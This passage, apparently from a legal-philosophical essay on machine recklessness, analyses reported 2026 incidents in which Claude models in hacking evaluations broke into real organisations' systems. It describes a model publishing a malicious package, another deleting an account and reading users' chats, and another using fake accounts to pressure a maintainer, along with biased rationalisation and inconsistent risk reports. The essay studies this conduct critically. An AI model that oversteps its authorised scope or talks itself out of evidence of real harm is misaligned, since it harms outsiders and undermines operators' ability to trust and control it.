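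*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target. When no legitimate way to reach the target seems available, they take actions that they can correctly identify as unethical afterwards. In four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, misconduct was at least as common when the agents had only an incentive as when they had an order. The agents were again asked about ethics separately, and after they had acted, so their answers can't show that they knew the actions were wrong at the time. But the pattern matches Shang and colleagues' finding that unsafe actions are far more common when there is no safe way to do the job. These agents may treat failing at the task as so bad that they will take almost any risk to avoid it. That would still be disregard if they knew of the risk when they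 acted.

The work on internal representations supports the other explanation, that p is present but unused. The models Chen and colleagues tested often preferred actions they had correctly judged should be blocked. In a test set of 60 forbidden actions, this happened in 16 cases with Qwen, 35 with Mistral and all 60 with Gemma. Yet when the researchers put the verdict "BLOCK" into the prompt, the preferences of all three models shifted strongly. Evidently, the models could respond to a written verdict, but being able to reach that verdict themselves had little influence on their choices.

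In those 60 cases, Gemma may have been like Stephenson, who presumably knew that straw burns but did not see that his own fire in the haystack was dangerous. However, a written "BLOCK" is an order as well as information, so a model that knew the rule and gave it no weight might also obey the order. To tell which was happening, researchers could write down the likely harm and its probability without the verdict, and see whether the model still preferred the forbidden action.

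## The 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems

Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

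*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to work out what a model knew when it did something dangerous. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and left long records. Anthropic's researchers could read the models' reasoning, interrupt them with questions, inspect their activations and restart the runs from chosen points.

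| Model | How it reached a real system | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. | Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used one machine's leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database. | Part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. | It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. | A real company that was part of the exercise |
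| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically, and it went looking for it. | It broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped. | Another competitor's target in a replica of the internet |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and its attempts to abandon the task failed. | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's information. | Part of the exercise |

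Of the four elements of recklessness, all but awareness are fairly easy to settle. The attacks put outsiders at risk, the models went ahead, and success in an exercise can't justify breaking into a stranger's computer. All 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package apparently belonged to security firms that inspect new software, which limited the damage, but anyone could have installed it while it was online.

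### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described all the incidents except the one involving Opus 4.6, which came to light later. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It also noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that nobody real could be affected, it wasn't aware of a risk and so wasn't reckless.

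In September, Anthropic withdrew this strong claim, saying it should not have described the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". British researchers investigating a similar incident had been more cautious, saying in early August that they did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

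The September assessment attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness. Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task "even when this could lead to harm", which doesn't require awareness of the risk. The House of Lords held that the two boys who lit newspapers behind the shop were not reckless, but they would be under Anthropic's definition if they had a habit of carrying on when this could lead to harm. The definition is reasonable for a company that wants to stop the behaviour, whatever its cause. But Anthropic's finding that the models were reckless doesn't establish whether they consciously disregarded a risk, which is what "reckless" means from here on.

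Anthropic was also assessing its own products. It published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis, and it signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR was to have access to further transcripts and employees who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate METR review from October, relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

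### How Mythos 5 dismissed its doubt

Mythos 5 planned to publish its package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. When it found that the site had protection against bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic explained in July that the model didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, which were genuine, and that it took the systems' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that the systems were staged.

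This is very close to version D of the folder example, in which the agent notes that it may be deleting the only copy and then argues itself out of that concern. Mythos 5 even stated what would follow if its doubt were correct.

People who do this are deceiving themselves, which can mean two things. One man may insist that his cough is nothing but avoid the doctor because he still suspects cancer. Another man's wishes may distort how he weighs the evidence until he sincerely believes he is well. Only the first man is still aware of the risk, although the second may be to blame for losing that awareness.

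Anthropic has good evidence that something distorted Mythos 5's judgment. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases (1%). It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

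The gap is less damning than it looks, because the copies didn't have the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. Anthropic also trains its models in many simulated environments, and suspects that this biases them towards concluding that they are in one. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Evidence that is 100 times more likely on the real internet should reduce those odds to 10 to 1, so the model could still reasonably call its surroundings simulated. But a second, independent piece of evidence that strong would make the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet, and Mythos 5 kept coming across such evidence for hours. A very good replica could explain several pieces of evidence at once, but Mythos 5 should still have become less confident that it was in a simulation as the evidence accumulated.

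The model became more confident that its actions would not affect real systems. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure was around 60% until action 170, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. An honest mistake based on the prompt would explain a low figure throughout, but not a fall from 88%.

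The figure later jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the long record with a summary, but it had fallen after an earlier summary. The jump is therefore only weak evidence that the model's accumulated reasoning had been suppressing its doubts.

### Whether the doubt made any difference

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the plan to test whether its view of its surroundings affected what it did. In some reruns, researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with these signs, compared with about 11% without them, but it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of reruns either way.

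If the 88% and the 45% describe the same set of reruns, then in at least 33% of them the model both said that the target might be real and went out of bounds. In one case it wrote that it was looking at either the real PyPI index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". This resembles version B, where the agent writes down the danger and deletes the folder anyway.

However, saying that the internet might be real is not the same as recognising that somebody might get hurt. When researchers asked the model at the end of such reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of its answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% in reruns where the researchers had added nothing. Some of the out-of-bounds actions were also not harmful in themselves. So some of that 33% may have involved only a passing remark about the internet, with no thought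 of a victim.

Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped the attack. When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model therefore gave some weight to whether a target was real, but it seems to have required near-certainty before it would hold back. A hunter is reckless if he fires into a rustling bush whenever he isn't certain that a person is behind it, even if he would never shoot at someone he could see.

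A rival explanation is that the model kept going out of momentum. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when there was one step in between, and in 40% when there were three. The reminder was still true and still in the text three steps later, so the model's own recent activity seems to have overridden it. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

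Momentum may well explain why Mythos 5 carried on, but it doesn't show that the model was unaware of the risk. A driver who notices ice on the road and keeps up his speed out of inertia has still disregarded the risk. Momentum would excuse the model only if it also made the model's knowledge of the danger unavailable when it acted. That may have happened later in the run, when the model's answers almost never acknowledged the danger.

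### Signs of a concealed doubt

If Mythos 5 still suspected that it was attacking real systems when it published the package, it was like the man who avoids the doctor because he suspects he is ill. Anthropic looked for such a suspicion by changing how it asked the model about possible harm. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model may have been hiding its concern from the operators, or the word "private" may have made a confession seem more appropriate, whatever the model believed. Anthropic says the effect isn't large.

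Researchers also challenged the model when it admitted some chance of harm. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, while in 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, so at least one of the two answers was not an honest report of a settled belief.

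If an attack would cause a real company 100 hours of work, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of five hours, and a 1% chance is an expected loss of one hour. Winning the exercise was worth far less than either loss to anyone. So if the model sincerely held either estimate while it acted, it was aware of an unjustifiable risk. However, it gave the estimates only because someone asked, so they may not show what it believed while acting.

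The evidence from the model's activations doesn't depend on its answers. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, to examine 234 actions whose accompanying text described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that typically come before a given word, detected signs of uncertainty slightly more often when the model called the environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

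These readings are some evidence of concealed doubt but far from proof. Autoencoders can produce false details, or identify a website as real even if Mythos 5 had not. It would help to know how often the same method gives a reading of "real" when a model is in an actual simulation. In 103 of 2,430 cases, the autoencoders also described the model's answer as a rationalisation, but this may just be an accurate description of text that argues for continuing. Anthropic calls the evidence from activations weak and inconclusive, and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

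The case that Mythos 5 was reckless is therefore much stronger for its decision to pursue the plan than for the publication itself. Around the time it committed to the plan, it raised the risk without being asked, wrote that the act would be wrong if the internet was real, and usually acknowledged possible harm when questioned. By publication, more than 1,000 actions later, there is little sign of that doubt except in the disputed readings of its activations. If it had lost the doubt by then, publishing the package was a mistake, though one that grew out of earlier recklessness. We might still call the whole course of action reckless, as we would if a man drove home drunk knowing the danger and had stopped thinking about it by the time he crashed. The judges in *Stephenson* also accepted that a defendant could be reckless about a risk he had noticed and then driven out of his mind.

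### A British investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in July. It found 19 actions beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's actions affected real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

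The institute's researchers ran a test similar to the ones proposed for the folder. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model, with simulated tools, from a summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary to include up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns.

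The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 reruns. The facts about the victim had never stopped it. This difference looks like indifference to the victim, although the instruction may also have drawn the model's attention to facts it was overlooking.

This result can be reconciled with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement ended the original attack if momentum makes older information less influential. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan, while the British researchers put theirs in a summary of earlier work, when the model was about to attack.

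The model may have thought of the danger only because it was asked, so the gap between its answers and its actions is not enough to show conscious disregard. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also searched the models' reasoning in runs where they kept attacking. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of these runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These are the better candidates for recklessness, though the models often added that the people or the environment were simulated. In the remaining runs, the written reasoning gives no sign that the model considered the danger.

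The researchers also studied how Mythos 5 justified its belief that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Poor reasoning alone should produce mistakes in both directions. The pattern may be slightly exaggerated, because bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook, but less capable Anthropic models also gave fewer invalid arguments than Mythos 5 did. The researchers conclude that the model's wish to finish the task probably shaped what it said about the evidence.

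### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 described the target company's site as a real website and the 433 people in its database as real users. When Anthropic interrupted it at various points in the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it said that it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise's network.

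Permission can determine whether an act is a crime. A demolition crew that flattens a house at the owner's request isn't reckless. If it flattens the wrong house because two streets have similar names, whether it was reckless depends on whether it realised that it might have the wrong address.

Opus 4.7 did recognise that possibility when researchers asked it to divide its confidence between three explanations. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. By that estimate, the chance that the company had not agreed to take part was too high to justify deleting a customer's account to win a game.

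There is little evidence that the model used this estimate, or a similar one, when nobody asked. In reruns of key moments, it questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no such permission. But they also asked what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, which made the question leading. These answers show that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but not that it was aware of this when it acted.

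Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system in about 69% of reruns from the original record. When researchers added proof that the business had existed for years, the rate was about 67%, as we would expect, since the model already thought the company was real. Adding a notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that access was just reading. A firmer prohibition in a message from the user reduced the rate to zero.

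So the model took account of permission once something raised the issue, which suggests that it had failed to apply what it knew and was negligent towards the company. But it may instead have been obeying prohibitions without caring about the harm. Researchers could test this by giving it evidence that the organisers had never contacted the company, without adding any prohibition.

The case for recklessness toward the company's users is somewhat stronger. Opus 4.7 noted that they were real people and then read their private chats. Even an arrangement with the company would not clearly have covered reading them. But there is no sign that the model considered the users' interests before it went ahead.

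### Two models that took strangers' machines for part of the exercise

The internal research model tried much harder to find out where it was. After its target disappeared, it ran tests and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning about whether the internet was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was, while others, such as replies that seemed impossibly quick, suggested a simulation. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that the neighbouring machines were there for other competitors.

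A person who sincerely but wrongly ruled out a risk in this way would not be reckless, though he could be negligent in how he reached his conclusion. Critics noticed this gap in *Caldwell*. Anthropic found that the research model's reasoning was biased, though less so than that of Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had classified only 31% that way. When asked later, it always admitted some bias, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real.

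The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic presented this as encouraging. In September, it reported that the model had stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. As Anthropic points out, a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept the model going at one point also kept it going at the next, it might never have stopped.

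Whether the model stopped depended on the conclusion it drew from the company's name. When researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every rerun. It stopped in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with an opening that called the internet simulated. This is the distinction in *Farmer* between having the facts and drawing the inference. In most reruns, the model saw a real company's name but failed to infer that it was attacking outsiders. An opening written by someone else strongly influences the model, but the result suggests that it gave real harm considerable weight once it accepted that the harm was possible.

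In every rerun where the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns of losing its target.

This model's answers give one hint of something worse than negligence. Researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans. A model with good principles that was deceiving itself would do this, but so would one that was honestly mistaken. Autoencoder descriptions gave a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210. On balance, negligence better describes this model's conduct.

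The early version of Opus 4.6 is closest to version A, where nothing in the agent registers the risk. It never called its surroundings simulated or questioned whether it was authorised, and in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. It considered that the machines might belong to unrelated outsiders in only 1% of the passages, all close together. If it attacked while that doubt was still available to it, it was briefly reckless; otherwise it was negligent. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in the same depth, and counts it in the model's favour that it tried eight times to abandon the task.

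### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

The incidents were too few to show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solutions were out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are poor evidence of recklessness, which requires disregarding a known risk. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

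In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computer systems were real but said that the people it met were bots or actors. It was wrong about the systems, which were simulated, but it still found a reason to think that nobody would get hurt. Anthropic worries about this habit even when the conclusion is correct, because a model may be unable to tell a simulation from the real world. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the language model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

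The reruns of the real incidents have other limitations. Small changes in the wording of a question altered the models' answers. Language models classified most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between two conditions more than any single percentage. When a rerun starts in the middle of an attack, the model may continue the attack partly because of what is already in the record.

A training experiment helps to explain the bias. Anthropic had omitted from Mythos 5's final training some exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It later trained another version from the same point midway through training, with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the new version's reasoning averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Learning to accept failure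 wouldn't obviously make a model better at recognising real websites, so the apparent improvement suggests that Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence at least partly because accepting it would have meant giving up.

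## The objection that machine awareness is only a way of speaking

Someone could accept every experiment described so far and still deny that any model has ever been reckless. On this view, saying that Mythos 5 "suspected" it was attacking a real system is like saying that the sun rises. It is convenient and everybody knows what it means, but it isn't literally true. Spelled out, the argument is:

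1. Recklessness requires a real mental state, namely awareness of a risk.
2. What we call awareness in a model is only a functional attribution. It describes the role that something plays in the model's behaviour, and there is no real mental state behind it.
3. So no model is aware of any risk, and no model can be reckless.

The first premise follows from the definition of recklessness, and some lawyers treat the second as obvious. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) write in *Operational Agency* that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind because it is "a non-sentient computational entity". Coddington and Aryana (2024) write in *Blurring the Line Between Human and Machine Minds* that such statements rest on an assumption in American law that human beings are conscious, that consciousness supports free will, and that people can therefore commit crimes.

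But the second premise needs an argument. We can describe a heart by its role, pumping blood, without implying that the heart isn't real. The objector has to name something that awareness requires and models lack. The main candidates are experience, meaning and a stake in what happens.

The objection also treats three separate questions as one: whether the model was aware of a risk, whether it is useful to say so, and whether that awareness would justify blaming the model. "The sun rises", for example, is useful to say but false. The four-year-old who tips the pram really is aware of the risk, but we don't blame her as we would an adult. Most legal writing on AI is about what is useful to say, though readers can easily mistake its conclusions for claims about what is true.

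### Experience

The example of the driver's zombie twin, who speeds past the school feeling nothing, suggested that recklessness requires access to information about a risk but doesn't require experience of it. If that is right, a model's lack of experience supports the objection only on the minority view that nothing can be aware of anything without experience.

Functionalists reject that view. They hold that what makes something a particular mental state is its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. A quartz clock has no pendulum, but it is still a clock because it keeps time. Likewise, if signs of danger produce a state in an agent, and that state enters into its reasoning, prompts warnings and can make it hold back, then the state is awareness of danger, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, saying that the state merely plays the role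 of awareness is like saying that a quartz clock merely plays the role of a clock. Functionalism is also easier to believe about awareness than about pain. Many philosophers doubt that any role could explain why a burn hurts, but find it less mysterious that someone can know where a fire is.

If functionalists are wrong about this, we need to know whether models have experiences, and asking them doesn't help much. As Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains, models learn from text by people, who say they are conscious, while companies instruct models to say they aren't. A test for internal signs of lying suggested that models claiming to be conscious were telling the truth and those denying it were lying, but that too could come from copying human text.

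Butlin, Long and colleagues examine how AI systems work instead. In 2023 they took five scientific approaches to consciousness (recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order, predictive processing and attention schema theories) and derived 14 "indicator properties" to look for in a machine. One of these, from global workspace theory, is a shared workspace. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they adopted this view as a working hypothesis because it makes the question testable. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

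That verdict is now three years old and came long before Anthropic's researchers found the J-space, which bears directly on the workspace indicators. The latest version of the method, presented in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses indicators to adjust our confidence that a system is conscious. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the 2025 paper also argues that the method can accommodate theories other than computational functionalism.

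Someone still has to decide how much to trust each theory. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model with 206 indicators. Experts estimate how likely an AI system is to have each indicator. The model then calculates the probability that the system is conscious under each of several views about what consciousness is, and averages these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each view is.

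Suppose you give 50% credence to a view on which an AI system has a 30% chance of being conscious, 30% to a view on which it has a 5% chance, and 20% to a biological view on which it has no chance. Your overall estimate is then 16.5%. If you move 30 points of credence from the first view to the biological one, the estimate falls to 7.5%, although you have learned nothing new about the system.

These figures may matter little for recklessness. Suppose tests have shown that an agent has access to information about a risk, and you are 80% confident that such access is enough for awareness. Suppose the remaining 20% goes to the view that awareness also requires experience. The agent then has about an 83% chance of being aware of the risk if you put the chance of experience at 16.5%, and about an 82% chance if you put it at 7.5%. This calculation leaves out the doubts about meaning and stakes.

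Some critics think the indicators could mislead us even about experience. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* describes a "perfect mirror", a system that has many of the indicators but whose apparent life story is maintained by replaceable infrastructure. An operator could copy it, restore it or swap its memories, so it has no single history of its own. The paper accepts that indicators can be evidence of consciousness, but argues that they don't show there is a single subject that has to live with the consequences of its actions. Whether there is such a subject may matter for punishment, but it matters much less for whether an agent was aware of a risk when it acted.

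### Meaning

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the prescribed reply and passes it back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If a message warned in Chinese that a folder might be the only copy, the man would not know that the folder existed.

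Searle distinguished original meaning, which people's thoughts have, from derived meaning. The word "danger" on a sign has derived meaning, because it means something only through the people who write and read it. On this view, everything in a language model also has only derived meaning.

This objection is a more serious threat to the claim that machines can be aware than a lack of experience is, because it also undermines access. Awareness of a risk has to be about something. If a pattern in the agent's activations isn't about the folder, making the pattern available for report and reasoning doesn't make the agent aware of the folder or any danger to it.

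One well-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. Another reply is that the man is cut off from what the symbols refer to, whereas an agent can check what it writes against a real server. Searle answered that if the room were connected to cameras and motors, the man would just receive more symbols.

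Some lawyers have compared AI agents to programmed machines that simply respond to their inputs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this comparison out of date, because agents can already deceive people by strategically withholding information. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument, since a rulebook could include rules for lying.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay give a better argument against the claim that a model's meaning all comes from its designers. Researchers have trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network may memorise answers for thousands of training steps while doing badly on new sums, then suddenly get the new ones right because it has found a general procedure. Nobody wrote that procedure into it. The name "Marion Starlight", which GPT-4 invented for Robespierre, is a similar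 case in language. Gervais and Nay accept that structure nobody designed is not yet understanding. But it weakens the comparison with a sign, which has no structure that bears on danger except what the sign-writer put there.

Unless Searle can explain what is special about brains, his argument would also show that they don't understand Chinese, since a single neuron understands no more Chinese than the man does. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that a program alone lacks, but he left it to science to discover what those powers are. Some biological theories of consciousness also tie it to specific properties of living neural tissue, and one of them may be right. Until somebody identifies the property and shows that awareness depends on it, the Chinese room is a good reason not to be certain that models are aware of risks, but a poor reason to be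 confident that they aren't.

### A stake in the outcome

According to the last version of the objection, nothing matters to a model, so it can't care too little about anybody, just as a falling rock can't be callous. For example, a model loses nothing when a colleague's records disappear.

Having no personal stake is no defence to a charge of recklessness. A fund manager who gambles with clients' savings may have nothing to lose, and that is part of why the gamble is reckless. The objector must therefore mean that a model cannot care about anything, whether its own interests or someone else's.

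Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, give a useful answer, although they assume that AI systems have no feelings or interests. Under what they regard as the prevailing theory of criminal culpability, people are culpable to the extent that their actions show insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. People show insufficient regard through mistakes about which reasons to recognise, how to weigh them and how to respond. The criminal law requires people not to act in ways that are inconsistent with giving their neighbours' interests proper weight, even if they feel no warmth towards those neighbours.

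Abbott and Sarch apply this to a company that learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and carries on as before. The company has a reason to stop and gives it too little weight, whether or not it feels anything. They think the same could be true of an AI system that, unlike a falling rock, can take people's interests into account but acts as if it hadn't considered them.

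In the simple model of disregard, w was likewise a weight and not a feeling. The agent that waited for a half-finished database migration, but shut down a computer with a video editor running, may have given the first loss more weight than the second. Gervais and Nay offer some evidence that agents also give weight to finishing their work. They told an agent to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never substituted an easier goal, even when it gave up.

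This shows that the agent, unlike a rock, pursued something, but it doesn't show how much weight the agent gave to anyone's losses. An independent repetition would be useful, because Claude Code, itself an AI agent, designed and ran the experiment and made a preliminary evaluation of the results with little human guidance.

The objector could reply that weighing a risk isn't the same as caring about it, because caring is a feeling. That may be true, but then the model's supposed lack of a stake is just a lack of experience again, which bears more on blame than on awareness.

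### Judging awareness by conduct

A popular defence of machine awareness is that nobody has ever seen human awareness either. Gervais and Nay rely heavily on this argument, citing *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required criminal intent for theft of government property but said that juries ordinarily infer it from circumstantial evidence. From this and similar cases, they conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a property of minds.

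Proponents of this objection are right about how courts find out what people intended, but that doesn't show that there is no intention to find. A detective may infer from footprints that there was a burglar, but the burglar is distinct from the footprints.

Their account fits contract law better than it fits recklessness. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a farm's owner signed an agreement to sell it and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious, whatever he privately thought. In *R v G*, by contrast, the House of Lords cleared the two boys because they had not seen a risk that a reasonable adult would have seen. If awareness were only a matter of how conduct looks to a reasonable observer, their actual state of mind could not have changed the outcome.

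Inferring a mental state from conduct also depends on what we already know about the defendant. Abbott and Sarch explain that juries use common knowledge about which mental states a person must have to behave as the defendant did. Nobody has comparable common knowledge about language models.

Suppose something that is aware of a danger is ten times as likely to give a warning about a folder as something that isn't. If you started with even odds of awareness, as you might for a human administrator, the warning should make you about 91% confident. If you started at 1% because you doubt that machines can be aware of anything, it should raise your confidence only to about 9%. Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 91%. But a follower of Searle shouldn't become any more confident, because on that view a machine that understands nothing could produce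 the same evidence just as often.

So evidence from conduct, activations and reruns can persuade someone who thinks machine awareness is unlikely, but we need philosophical arguments to persuade someone who thinks it is impossible.

### Companies that know things

Courts convict companies of crimes that require knowledge, although hardly anyone thinks a company has experiences. If a company can know something without experiencing anything, perhaps a model can too.

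A company can acquire a guilty mind in two main ways. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, a court treats an employee's state of mind as the company's if the employee was doing their job and acting in the company's interests. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court adds together what several employees knew. A US appeals court accepted a version of this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England.

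However, the comparison with a company fails. Mukherjee and Chang observe that *respondeat superior* still presupposes a culpable human whose intent a court can attribute to the company. Somebody at the polluting company read the report about the drinking water and understood it. When an agent deletes a folder at three in the morning, there may be no such person. The company example shows that an organisation can know things without having experiences beyond those of its members, but not that knowledge can exist where nobody has any experiences.

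Collective knowledge is an even weaker precedent. Suppose one clerk knows that a tank is leaking and another knows that the town takes its water from the stream beside the tank, but they never speak. Together they know everything needed to see the danger, yet nobody has drawn the inference that *Farmer* requires. Abbott and Sarch describe the doctrine as pretending that an organisation knew facts which it had culpably prevented itself from learning. The pretence may be good policy, since companies shouldn't profit from keeping their staff uninformed, but it can't show that the organisation actually knew those facts.

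Unlike the company, an agent can have both facts in the same text, where a single model can put them together. So if an agent is aware of a danger, it is aware in a more ordinary sense than a company with two silent clerks is.

AI systems also make it harder to determine what a company knows. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes measuring how reliable a company's AI systems are as sources of knowledge. A company could be reckless if it deploys a system despite poor results in validation tests, and it would be negligent if it never built the means to discover the system's flaws. The paper's example of negligence is a medical diagnosis system trained mostly on data from one demographic group. In both cases people in the company are at fault, whatever the system was aware of.

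### Rules that don't need a guilty machine

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to keep companies from escaping liability by replacing employees with software that has no guilty mind. They accept that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and judge the people behind it by objective standards such as reasonable care.

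For example, someone asks a chatbot to list another person's crimes, and it makes some up. Ayres and Balkin think a court should ask whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable care to prevent defamation, much as it would ask about a defective product. They see no point in asking whether the chatbot itself was reckless about the truth. Users who publish the list can be liable too, because they do have intentions and should know that chatbots make things up.

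They argue that the best reason to ask what a defendant actually thought is to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for remarks they thought were harmless, they would be afraid to speak. This is why the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Counterman v. Colorado*, required prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding of their effect. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution doesn't silence it.

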